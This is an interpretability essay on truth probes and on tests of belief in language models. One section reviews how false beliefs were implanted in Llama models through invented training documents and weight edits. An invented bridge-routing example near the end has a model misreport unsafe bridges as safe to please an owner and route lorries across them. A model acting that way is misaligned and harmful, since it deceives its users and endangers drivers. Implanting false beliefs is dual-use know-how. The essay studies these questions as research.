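Claims that language models have a "truth direction" are a good test of these distinctions. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) describes the earlier work. Collin Burns and colleagues separated true statements from false ones without labelled examples, and Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell separated them with a nonlinear classifier. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then reported that a single linear direction worked across topics and sentence structures. But Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers failed when "not" was added to the statements. In 2024, Lennart Bürger and colleagues proposed that models have two relevant directions, one that tracks truth with or without "not" and another that reverses when "not" is added.

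Most of this research measures transfer by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. AUROC is 1 for a perfect probe, 0.5 for a useless one, and 0 for one that always ranks false sentences higher. It doesn't change if you add a constant to every score or multiply them all by a positive number. An AUROC near 1 in a new group therefore shows that the loading has kept its sign and is large compared with the error, but not that the loading or the intercept is the same as before.

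In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on plain statements about six topics, including cities, inventors and chemical symbols. They then tested the probes on negated statements about the same topics, using eight of Meta's Llama models. They counted transfer to a topic as successful if the AUROC was above 0.5.

| Models | Topics with successful transfer |
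|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B and its chat version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned | 6 of 6 |

Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently. As a control, they also trained probes on a Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, using one topic, and got AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. The trend across models is suggestive, but only four of the models are original, and the rest are further-trained versions of those four. The better models also mostly belong to a newer generation, and Bao and colleagues probed only one layer in each model.

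How well a probe transfers depends heavily on the layer it reads. Poulis and colleagues trained truth probes at every layer of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on sentences of this kind. On negated sentences like "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, which means they consistently scored false sentences as more likely to be true than true ones. Probes from the middle layers transferred well to negated sentences.

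The early layers probably register whether the city belongs to the country, and the model applies the "not" later. That early signal would be the XOR state from the earlier example. Poulis and colleagues suggest that the early probes capture surface features rather than truth. But a probe that detected only the word "not" would give all the negated sentences about the same score, for an AUROC of about 0.5, so it wouldn't reverse. A probe that is wrong every time needs as much information about cities and countries as one that is right every time.

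Let t be +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let r be +1 if the sentence would be true without any "not" and −1 otherwise. Suppose a probe's score is gt + qr. The loading on truth is g + q for plain sentences, where r equals t, and g − q for negated sentences, where r equals −t.

| Invented layer | g | q | Loading for plain sentences | Loading for negated sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
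| Early | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Transitional | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Later | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

A probe trained only on plain sentences can't distinguish t from r, because they are identical in those sentences. Whichever one it learns, it will be equally accurate on new plain sentences. Even in the later layer of this example, where the probe transfers well, the loadings differ (0.5 and 0.3), so metric invariance fails.

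Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation was explained by each of the two directions that Bürger's team proposed. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% and the general one about 10%. At layer 12 they explained about 33% each, and by layer 16 the general one explained more. Bürger and colleagues had analysed layer 12, so their two directions may describe how the model represents truth at one stage of its processing rather than throughout.

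This also complicates the trend with capability. Bao and colleagues probed the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B at layer 13 and the original at layer 12, which is around the transition. They chose layers by how well true and false statements separated, but in Llama-2-7B only one topic had a clear peak in separation. Llama-2-7B's score of 0 out of 6 could mean that it has no consistent truth direction or that they probed it at too early a layer. Probing every layer of all eight models would help settle this.

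### From one task to another

Some tests of transfer change the whole task, not just one word as negation does. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) had Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, answer questions from seven datasets. Another language model marked the answers, and the researchers trained a probe on each dataset to predict from Qwen's activations whether an answer was correct. Probes transferred fairly well among three datasets of general-knowledge questions, but poorly to or from biology and mathematics.

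Probes trained on six datasets at once did substantially worse on a seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself, and so did a classifier with 16 nonlinear components. Azizian and colleagues also combined the directions from the six datasets, using labelled examples from the seventh to choose the best combination, but it still fell short.

Poulis and colleagues found that probes can fail to transfer even when the subject matter stays the same. At layer 25, probes trained on simple statements about cities transferred to negated statements and to pairs of statements joined by "and". They mostly failed on statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, compared with 0.82 for one trained on lists of five, so the activations contained information that the first probe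 missed. In-domain performance fell once the lists had three cities, perhaps because the model can check whether two cities are both in the country without counting. The harder statements were also longer, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

A probe can transfer between tasks that are not alike. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe at layer 25 to detect whether a statement in the input was true, using equations with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52. It had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the simple factual tasks. Azizian and colleagues found that mathematics is isolated, but their labels described a different property, whether the model's own answer was correct. A probe for correct answers could work on mathematics problems partly by detecting how hard they are, and signs of a hard mathematics problem may not help with a question about biology.

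Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on factual statements also beat chance on question-answering datasets. On MMLU, a broad exam-style dataset, they even did better than probes trained on part of MMLU itself, which is difficult to explain if every task has its own unrelated truth direction. The papers also use different standards for success. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.75 on a new task where a probe trained for that task reaches 0.95. Bao and colleagues would call this successful transfer because the probe beats chance by 0.25, while Azizian and colleagues would count it as a substantial drop because the probe scores 0.20 below the one trained for the task.

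Both teams also tested whether a threshold can be reused, which these AUROCs don't show. Azizian and colleagues wanted a probe to accept at most 30% of wrong answers on a dataset it hadn't been trained on. With ordinary thresholds, probes accepted 34% on average, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. A standard statistical correction reduced the average to 25%, but probes still accepted at least 47% in the worst fifth of cases. With a more cautious correction, probes accepted only 9% of wrong answers on average, but they also rejected 76% of the correct ones.

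Bao and colleagues applied a probe trained on factual statements to sampled answers to trivia questions, and kept the answers it rated more likely true than false. This kept 80.3% of the answers and raised accuracy from 55.3% to 64.1%. These figures imply that the probe accepted 93% of the correct answers and 65% of the wrong ones, so this threshold did not reliably block false answers. A shifted intercept could explain this, or the probe may not rank correct answers far enough above wrong ones, in which case no threshold would work well.

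### Why the angle between probes is a poor test

Researchers often compare two truth probes by the angle between their directions, usually reported as a cosine. The cosine depends only on the weights, but whether two probes agree depends on the activations too. For probes with weights u and v, the correlation between scores is

corr = (u · Σv) / √((u · Σu)(v · Σv))

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which contains the variance of each activation entry and how the entries vary together. In general, we can rely on the cosine to give the same answer only if every entry has the same variance and no two entries are correlated.

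Suppose an activation vector has two entries, each with variance 1, whose correlation is 0.9. A probe with weights (1, 0) returns the first entry, and one with weights (0, 1) returns the second. The two weight vectors are perpendicular, so their cosine similarity is 0, but the probes' scores have a correlation of 0.9.

Almost parallel weights can also give uncorrelated scores. Suppose the activations have two independent entries, with variances of 1 and 100. The weights (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine of (1 − 0.01) / (1 + 0.01) = 0.98, but the covariance of their scores is 1 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 100 = 0. If we divide the second entry by 10, both entries have a variance of 1, and the weights must become (1, 1) and (1, −1) to leave the scores unchanged. These new weights have a cosine of 0. The angle between the weights therefore depends on the units in which we record the activations.

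Correlation also has a limitation, because it depends on the inputs. If the two entries in the first example are uncorrelated for sentences about another topic, the correlation between the scores will fall from 0.9 to 0. A low cosine is therefore a good reason to check whether two probes still agree on new inputs. Probes with exactly the same direction always rank inputs in the same order, but both might be tracking sentence length, so we still need labels to know whether they detect truth.

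Poulis and colleagues report similar mismatches in a real model. They compared probes trained on bare statements with probes trained after the model had been asked whether the statement was correct. For the simplest factual tasks, the two probes' directions became almost perpendicular, but the bare-statement probes lost accuracy sharply on the question prompts only at particular layers. For the counting tasks, the directions were more alike in the last layers, yet the probes transferred consistently badly. Putting irrelevant words such as "Green table running bright" before the statement also changed the directions, but less than the correctness question did. With these words added, probes transferred between tasks about as well as they did for bare statements.

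Azizian and colleagues base the claim in their title on the angles between probes. They call most pairs nearly orthogonal because their cosines are below 0.5, which means the angles are over 60 degrees. But Qwen's activations have 3,584 entries, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine with a magnitude of only about 0.02, so a cosine of 0.3 would be far larger than unrelated directions typically produce. Across the pairs of datasets, probes with more similar directions lost less accuracy on each other's data. The correlation was 0.59, so similarity accounted for about 35% of the variation. They call the geometry the cause of the lost accuracy, but a correlation can't establish that.

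Two of their other arguments have similar weaknesses. They trained sparse probes, which use few entries, and found that probes for different tasks used mostly different ones. But when two entries carry nearly the same information, a sparse probe may use one for the first task and the other for the second, as in the example with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). They also found that the sum of the separately trained probes worked about as well as one probe trained on all the data, and inferred that the directions must be nearly orthogonal because overlapping ones would interfere. But only opposing directions would cancel, while similar ones would reinforce each other.

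The transfer failures don't depend on these arguments, and they remain good evidence that a probe for correct answers doesn't measure the same thing in every task. If we set the angles aside, the three studies conflict less than they seem to.

| Study | What the labels describe | Layers probed | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azizian and colleagues | Mainly whether the model's own answer is correct | The last layer and one at 75% depth | Fairly good among general-knowledge datasets, poor for biology and mathematics |
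| Bao and colleagues | Mainly whether an input statement is true | One per model | To negated statements on 0 to 6 of 6 topics, depending on the model |
| Poulis and colleagues | Whether an input statement is true | All | Reversed for negated statements in early layers and good later; poor for counting and harder arithmetic |

The evidence best supports the claim that, in the middle and later layers of some models, a direction separates true from false simple factual statements, with or without "not". It is a stronger claim to say that such a model has "a truth direction" without naming the layer and the kind of statement, and a still stronger one to say that the model believes such statements.

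### Comparing mechanisms between models

A probe can't usually be carried over to a separately trained model, so researchers who want to generalise a finding often ask whether the two models share a mechanism. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes five ways in which mechanisms can correspond:

- Functional: the parts do the same job.
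- Positional: they are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth.
- Developmental: they appear at a similar point in training.
- Relational: they interact with other parts in similar ways.
- Configurational: they occupy similar regions of the space of weights or activations.

Trott regards functional correspondence as the minimum for calling two circuits the same. Comparing lists of attention heads won't establish that correspondence, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Head 1 in one model may do the job of head 7 in another, even if both models have the same design and training data.

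To test two of the other kinds, Trott studied attention heads that attend to the previous token. The circuit for continuing repeated sequences relies on these heads. He used Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds for each. At 16 points during training, he gave the models short stories and recorded the average share of attention that each head paid to the previous token. In all four sizes, the strongest such head emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. Its location varied much more. In the smallest model, for example, it was in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others.

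The curves of attention over training correlated at 0.99 on average between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes, but this is weaker evidence of agreement in timing than it looks, because any two curves that start low, rise and then level off will correlate strongly. Trott also found that larger models reached a higher peak. However, the score was the maximum over all heads, and larger Pythia models have more heads, so their maximum could be higher even if individual heads were no more specialised. In that case, the measure would not be invariant between sizes. Trott notes that he identified the heads by where they attend and didn't test what they contribute to the model's predictions, so it remains open whether they have the same function in different models.

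Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to test whether two models use the same algorithm without describing that algorithm. Méloux and colleagues found that one network can fit many algorithms and one algorithm can fit many circuits, so comparing a single pair of circuits proves little. Sun and Toneva instead call two interpretations equivalent if every model that fits one also fits the other.

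Nobody can list every such model, so they make a sample. They take each model and alter parts outside the circuit for the task, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. They then check whether a model's activations are at least as similar to those of its own variant as to those of the other model. Two sets of activations count as similar if a linear transformation can closely convert each into the other, which avoids having to match individual entries. Each round makes this comparison once from each model's side. If a model's own variant wins s times in n rounds, the score, called congruity, is

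1 − |s/n − 1|

If the models use the same algorithm, their own variants should win about half the time. For example, 104 wins out of a possible 200 over 100 rounds give a congruity of 0.96, while 190 wins give 0.10.

Sun and Toneva first tested this on models whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and generated 100 networks for each. Four of the algorithms were based on sorting and two on counting. Congruity was high for networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so it may also reflect how closely two algorithms are related.

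They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the indirect-object task. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models of two sizes share one circuit and Pythia models of different sizes share another. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, and 0.13 between them. If this holds up, researchers could learn about a model with 2.8 billion parameters by interpreting one with 160 million. But GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in training data and design, either of which could make their activations differ. A useful discriminant test would use a task that both families are known to solve in the same way. If congruity between the families was still low, the measure would be detecting model family rather than algorithm. The method also requires a known circuit for each model, and a mistake in the circuit could produce variants that no longer use the same algorithm.

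Sun and Toneva prove that different activations imply different interpretations, but only under certain conditions. If the activations differ by d, the interpretations must differ by at least

(d − s) / (L + 1)

Here s allows for differences in the models' outputs and for activations that aren't linearly related to those outputs. L is the most the activations can change per unit of change in the circuit. If d is 0.8, s is 0.2 and L is 2, the interpretations differ by at least 0.2. With the same d, if s is 0.8 or more, no minimum difference is guaranteed. A matching upper limit is loose when an interpretation is general enough to fit very different circuits. Similar activations are therefore weak evidence of a shared algorithm in that case.

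The meaning of a congruity score may change between tasks. Sun and Toneva found a congruity of 0.48 between GPT-2's next-token prediction and its identification of parts of speech. That is slightly above the average for the sorting group, but nobody knows whether 0.48 in a language model indicates as much similarity as it would between networks that check lists of numbers. High congruity also wouldn't justify reusing a threshold. If one model's activations were twice another's, a linear transformation would convert each into the other perfectly, but a probe moved from the first model to the second would have its loading doubled or halved.

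## Testing whether reports, choices and internal states measure one belief

Even a reliable truth direction isn't enough to establish what a model believes, because the model could represent a proposition without treating it as true in its reasoning and choices across many situations. For example, it might suppose that a bridge is safe in order to work out what follows, or track what a character in a story thinks.

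Researchers can look for a belief in a model's reports, in its choices when something depends on the answer, and in probe readings of its activations. If all three measure the same belief, they should agree across situations.

### Four requirements

Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein showed that some truth classifiers fail on sentences containing "not". They later proposed four requirements for attributing beliefs to language models: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) cites these requirements as an alternative to relying on a single verbal report. Each requirement suggests a test for a state that supposedly carries a model's beliefs.

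| Requirement | What it asks of the state | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It mostly matches the facts where the model had a good chance to learn them | Compare probe scores with the truth of well-known statements |
| Coherence | Its values for related statements fit together | Check that the probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1 |
| Uniformity | It works the same way across subjects | Train a probe on cities and test it on chemistry |
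| Use | The model relies on it | Change the state and see whether answers and choices change to match |

A probe can classify statements correctly without giving them coherent probabilities. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.9 to "The bridge is safe" and 0.6 to "The bridge is not safe". If the bridge is safe and the cut-off is 0.7, the probe classifies both statements correctly. But the probabilities add up to 1.5 instead of 1, so they can't be coherent degrees of belief.

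No believer meets these requirements perfectly. People also give probabilities that don't add up, and a state that was always accurate could never carry a false belief. Researchers therefore have to decide how much failure to accept. Uniformity requires a kind of transfer that truth probes often fail to show, and use is one of Harding's conditions for representation, so claims about belief face the difficulties of establishing both.

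### Reading whole thoughts from a network

Philosophers call beliefs, desires and similar states propositional attitudes, because each is an attitude to a proposition. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) argues that researchers should try to read these attitudes from networks, because finding concepts isn't enough. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, the model may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Identifying the whole proposition isn't enough either, because a model that believes a war has started is very different from one that has a war as its goal.

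Chalmers's long-term aim is a "thought log", a running record of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might show the goal of winning, a judgement, held with 80% confidence, that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. A complete log may be impossible, because a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every proposition q. Chalmers suggests logging only the most significant attitudes or the ones active at the time. He expects a network to store its inactive beliefs in its weights, so a probe on activations could miss a belief until some input made it active.

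Existing methods fall well short of this. A probe needs training examples whose truth researchers already know, usually reads one proposition at a time, and doesn't obviously extend from beliefs to goals. Chalmers describes a partial advance by Feng and colleagues in 2024. They used separate probes to find names, countries and which name went with which country, and so could read out "Greg lives in Italy". Sparse autoencoders mostly return concepts rather than propositions, and no dictionary could have an entry for every proposition. A model's written reasoning consists of sentences, but it can omit or misstate what led to the answer.

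Editing a model's weights has also changed some of its answers without fully changing a belief. Researchers edited GPT-J, an open language model, to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But in later tests of such edits, the prompt "Rome has a tower called" didn't elicit the Eiffel Tower's name.

### A pattern in behaviour or a state inside the model

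Philosophers disagree about which measurements could establish that someone holds a belief. Chalmers traces two approaches to the 1970s. Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could work out a stranger's beliefs, desires and meanings from behaviour alone. David Lewis let the interpreter use every physical fact about the stranger, including what happens in the brain.

On a behavioural view, a belief is a stable pattern in what a system says and does, including what it would do in situations that haven't arisen. Two versions are Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" and Eric Schwitzgebel's "superficialism", which Freedman and Toni use to interpret their results. The evidence for a belief is then the system's reports, choices and inferences. A probe is useful if it helps to predict these, but a model can have a belief even if no probe finds it.

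On an internal view of belief, the behaviour must also come from a suitable internal state, such as one that carries information about the proposition and guides reasoning and action. Behaviour is therefore evidence of the state, not the belief itself. Probes and interventions can test for the state directly.

Ned Block challenged behavioural views of belief in 1981 by imagining a machine that looks up a stored reply to every possible conversation so far. Its replies would show all the right patterns, yet it seems wrong to say that the machine believes any of them. Defenders of behavioural views can answer that the table would be impossibly large, and that any real system with such consistent behaviour must work differently. Views that require suitable internal states have trouble specifying those states without excluding an alien that behaves as we do but has a very different brain.

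### One number behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) turn the behavioural view into a statistical test. They ask whether one number per case, which they interpret as a degree of belief, can predict how a model responds to many different prompts about that case.

The study used three settings with 500 cases each. In the medical setting, the model judges whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, based on data from a US health survey. In the social setting, it reads part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to identify the werewolves hidden among them, and judges whether a certain player is a werewolf. In the scientific setting, it reads about two conditions in a social science experiment and judges which will have the higher average outcome. Each case has 16 prompts, shown here for kidney disease.

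| Kind of prompt | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical probability | 1 | Estimate the probability of kidney disease |
| Choice from five categories | 2 | Choose from "very unlikely" to "very likely" |
| Plain decision | 1 | Recommend screening or not |
| Decision with a threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability is at least 20% |
| Decision with costs | 4 | Missing a case costs 4 times as much as a needless screening |
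| Bet | 4 | Gain 4 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not |

The threshold, cost and bet examples all imply the same action. If the probability of disease is *p*, the bet yields 4*p* − (1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 1 points on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 20%. The other versions match in the same way at 5%, 10% and 33.3%.

Let *z* be the degree of belief, between 0 and 1. In the statistical model, the stated probability varies randomly around *z*, and the chance of an affirmative decision depends on *z* like this:

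logit Pr(yes) = α + β logit(*z*), with β > 0

The logit of a probability *p* is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Each prompt has its own α and β, which work like the intercept and loading in a factor model. For example, if α is 2.2 and β is 2, the chance of recommending screening is 10% when *z* is 0.1, 50% when it is 0.25, and 90% when it is 0.5.

Smolin and Wilder kept the formula simple because a flexible enough formula could encode any set of answers in one number. The flexible maps that Sutter and colleagues used to align networks with algorithms had the same weakness. The statistical model also treats the 16 answers as independent for any given value of *z*, so *z* has to account for everything the answers have in common.

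The researchers fitted this model separately for nine language models, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, and tested it on the 20% of cases they had set aside. They estimated *z* from the three probability judgements and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. Their main measure was the concordance index, which extends AUROC to answers with more than two values. The most capable models scored 0.8 to 0.95, and the predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. Weaker models scored much lower. Using two hidden numbers instead of one, or a more flexible curve, made no detectable difference.

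In a harder test, they fitted a shared formula to two of the three framings (thresholds, costs and bets) and predicted decisions in the third. They also fitted it in two settings and tested it in the third. Predictions stayed accurate for the most capable models, with AUROCs close to 1, but became much worse for weaker models.

The stated probability summarized *z* well. For the best models, it alone achieved over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance that all the other answers achieved together. For example, if the other answers gave a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability gave 0.87, where chance is 0.50, the share would be 0.37 / 0.40 = 92.5%.

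A model's answers can seem to conflict even when *z* predicts them all. For example, a model might state a probability of 30% but decline a bet whose payoffs make it worthwhile above 20%, because it accepts the bet only when *z* is above 40%. Weaker models often needed a higher *z* to act when the prompt described a bet, whereas the strongest models came close to the instructed thresholds in every framing. Smolin and Wilder point out that declining a favourable bet could also reflect dislike of risk.

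They also tested whether a belief belongs to the model as a whole or to a particular run. Two models each produced five lines of reasoning about a case, then gave a probability five times after each one. About half the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the lines of reasoning. A researcher who compares a report from one run with a probe score from another may therefore find that they disagree even if both are accurate.

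### What else could produce the fit?

These results show that the answers of capable models vary together much as we would expect if they reflected a degree of belief. But a simple medical risk calculator that gives a probability and recommends screening above a threshold would show the same pattern. Chalmers is willing to say that a thermostat represents the temperature and has a goal, in a generalised sense that doesn't require a mind. The calculator might have a belief about the patient in that sense, but most people mean more by "belief".

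A shared response habit might also explain why the answers vary together. In all 13 kidney decisions, the affirmative answer is the appropriate one for a patient who has the disease. If some patient profiles make a model more inclined to agree, recommend and accept, its decisions will rise and fall together, and its probability judgements may do so too. Researchers could test for this by adding a bet that the patient does not have the disease. If the model becomes more confident that the patient has the disease, it should be more likely to accept the original bet and less likely to accept the new one, whereas a habit of agreeing should make it more likely to accept both.

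The kidney prompts also all ask the model to reason before it answers. The model might work out a similar estimate each time and base its answer on that text, without any earlier state containing the estimate. That would probably count as belief on a behavioural view, but an internal view would require evidence about the activations, which Smolin and Wilder didn't measure. They leave open whether belief needs a particular kind of internal state.

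Their test covers only part of what belief involves. All the prompts for a case concern the same yes-or-no question, so the study provides little evidence about whether a model correctly infers one belief from another. A model that consistently pretended to hold a belief would also fit the results, because no prompt gave it a reason to stop pretending.

### Stated reasons and the structure of choices

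A model that reports its beliefs accurately may still misreport why it chose something. Freedman and Toni studied this by asking models to choose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each option had four attributes rated low, medium or high, which for drugs were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Neither option was better on all four. The model also had to name the attribute that mattered most.

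The researchers used each model's choices on 400 problems per theme to estimate the weight of each attribute:

logit Pr(A) = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄

Each d is option A's advantage on one attribute, from −2 to 2. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.2 and safety 0.9. If A is one level better on efficacy and two levels better on safety, efficacy contributes 1.2 and safety 1.8. Safety is then the main driver of that choice, although efficacy has the larger weight.

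Across four models, each tested with more and with less reasoning, the formula predicted 80.4% of choices on 100 new problems per theme. A rule that weighted all attributes equally predicted 69.2%. The attribute the model named matched the one calculated to have driven its choice only 61.0% of the time.

This gap makes the stated reasons look worse than they are. Freedman and Toni defined the driver by the option the formula predicted, so when the prediction was wrong, a sensible reason for the model's actual choice couldn't match. If every match came from a correctly predicted choice, the stated reasons matched in 61.0 / 80.4 = 76% of those cases. Many of the other mismatches were probably close calls. When they defined the driver by the actual choice, disagreement was 42% in the quarter of cases where the top two attributes' contributions were closest, but 11% in the quarter where they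 were furthest apart.

Some of the mismatches seem to be real. In 314 cases where the stated and calculated drivers differed, removing the calculated driver from the prompt changed the choice 59% of the time, compared with 36% for the stated one. The stated reasons weren't arbitrary, though. When the researchers replaced durability with something irrelevant, such as the thickness of the label's border, models named the irrelevant attribute in at most 0.3% of cases.

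Freedman and Toni also asked the models separately to score how decisive each attribute was. The choices implied by these scores were more consistent across rewordings and repetitions than the models' direct choices, but they matched the formula's predictions less well. The scores may therefore be consistent but still measure the wrong thing.

They interpret the results as evidence of a weak "superficial belief", limited to this kind of decision. Whether the weights reflect beliefs at all is debatable. A model might favour safe drugs because it believes safety does most for patients over five years, or because it cares more about safety than about the outcome it was asked to improve. Choices alone are often not enough to separate what a system believes from what it wants. Smolin and Wilder reduce this problem by stating the payoffs, but this works only if the model adopts those payoffs as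 its goal.

### Implanting a false belief

A measure of belief is easier to evaluate when researchers have tried to create the belief themselves. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Some were plausible claims about recent events, while others contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They tried persuasive system prompts, direct edits to the weights, and further training on 40,000 invented documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They then tested belief depth, which they define as generality, robustness and similarity to real knowledge inside the model.

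The tests of generality checked whether the model applied a claim without being asked about it. One false claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last. Models usually applied claims implanted by prompting or document training, except for some of the least plausible, but generally didn't apply claims implanted by weight edits.

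To test robustness, the researchers told the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find errors in a text that supported the claim, and had another model argue against it for four turns. Models trained on documents mostly maintained the claims, except for some of the least plausible, while prompted models often abandoned theirs. Longer reasoning made little difference in a separate test on Qwen3-32B. In a transcript Anthropic published, the model still recommends 450°F after nearly 1,000 tokens of reasoning.

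As a control, Slocum and colleagues told a model to pretend that a claim was true. It did well on direct questions but poorly when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. Direct questions alone therefore can't distinguish belief from pretence. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models to accept facts supplied in the prompt. This worked better than prompting an ordinary model, but the beliefs held up less well under repeated push-back than beliefs from ordinary document training. The comparison was uneven, because ordinary training used 10,000 documents per fact and the new method used 200 to 500.

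Even behavioural tests can give conflicting results for the same claim. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Schwitzgebel calls similar human cases "in-between believing", and Chalmers suggests extending the idea to AI systems whose answers depend on how someone asks. On this view, there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether the model believes the law.

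Slocum and colleagues also used a truth probe trained on 200 general-knowledge statements. The probe usually classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false, whether the models had been prompted with the claim or trained on documents asserting it. But the prompted models often abandoned the claim when challenged. The probe may therefore detect what a model treats as true in the current context, even if the model would later abandon it.

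They then tried a stricter probe on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in the model, and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained the probe to separate truth from falsehood on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. The probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about conceivable earlier events.

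A probe that detects a false claim doesn't show that the model disbelieves it. The invented documents used more words for surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe seemed to rely partly on how normal a statement was. Slocum and colleagues included implanted true facts so that the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting which facts were implanted, but the false ones may have differed from the true ones in ways other than being false. A probe's failure to detect a false claim is also limited evidence that the model believes it, because a nonlinear probe, or a linear one trained on more topics, might have succeeded.

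### When the measurements part under pressure

Suppose a model plans routes for lorries, and its records show that 100 bridges are unsafe. For each bridge, researchers record what the model reports, whether its route avoids the bridge, and how a truth probe classifies the statement "This bridge is safe". They repeat the test with an owner who insists on hearing that the bridge is safe, and again with an owner who also demands a route across it.

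| Invented situation | Reports "unsafe" | Avoids the bridge | Probe reads "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 97 | 96 | 95 |
| Pressure on the report | 20 | 91 | 94 |
| Pressure on the report and the route | 18 | 24 | 94 |

On ordinary questions, the three measurements agree so closely that any one could replace the others. Someone with a behavioural view would say the model believes nearly all the bridges are unsafe. Someone with an internal view would probably agree, but would also want an intervention to show that the model uses the state the probe detects.

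When the owner presses only for a different report, the model avoids at least 91 − 20 = 71 bridges that it doesn't report as unsafe. On a behavioural view, which considers both reports and routes, the best explanation is that the model still believes the bridges are unsafe and is telling the owner what he wants to hear. The probe supports the same conclusion on an internal view. If we judged by reports alone, we might think the model had changed its mind.

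The two views may diverge when the owner also demands the route. Most of the model's words and choices now fit a belief that the bridges are safe, but a behavioural view needs more behaviour to decide whether the model holds that belief. If the model warns the driver, or avoids the bridge again as soon as the owner leaves, it was only complying. If it keeps sending lorries across in new situations where nobody presses it to, it has come to believe that the bridge is safe, whatever the probe reads.

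On an internal view, the probe's 94 is evidence that the model has kept its original belief only if the score still means the same thing under pressure. Researchers could test this with 100 safe bridges and an owner who insists on being told that they are unsafe. If the probe reads "unsafe" for most of those as well, it may be responding to the pressure, and the 94 is weak evidence. If it still reads "safe", the model has kept the information. Researchers would then need to change the state that the probe reads and check whether any answer, route or warning changes, because a state that no longer affects any of these doesn't meet the requirement of use.

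## Deciding what to claim when methods disagree

When pressure from an owner makes a model's reports, routes and probe readings diverge, researchers can fault one of the instruments, split the term in two, describe the network more coarsely, restrict the claim, report only the operational result, or give up the term. Any of these can be right, but researchers can also use any of them to protect a favourite claim from evidence against it.

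### Six responses to a disagreement

When two instruments disagree, researchers need evidence beyond the disagreement, such as a failed control, to conclude that one of them is faulty. The most common abuse is to look for faults only in the instrument that gave the unwelcome result. Nearly every instrument has faults, so a fair researcher tests both equally hard.

Splitting a term makes sense when the new terms help predict more than the results of the tests that first separated them. Mineralogists split "jade" in the nineteenth century after finding that the name covered two minerals, nephrite and jadeite, which also differ in density and hardness. Splitting the "truth direction" into a general direction and one that reverses when a sentence is negated has some support, because it helps explain why probes fail on negated sentences in early layers but not in later ones. But splitting "truth"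 into "probe-truth" and "deletion-truth" would only rename the disagreement if the first term predicted only probe scores and the second only the effects of deletion.

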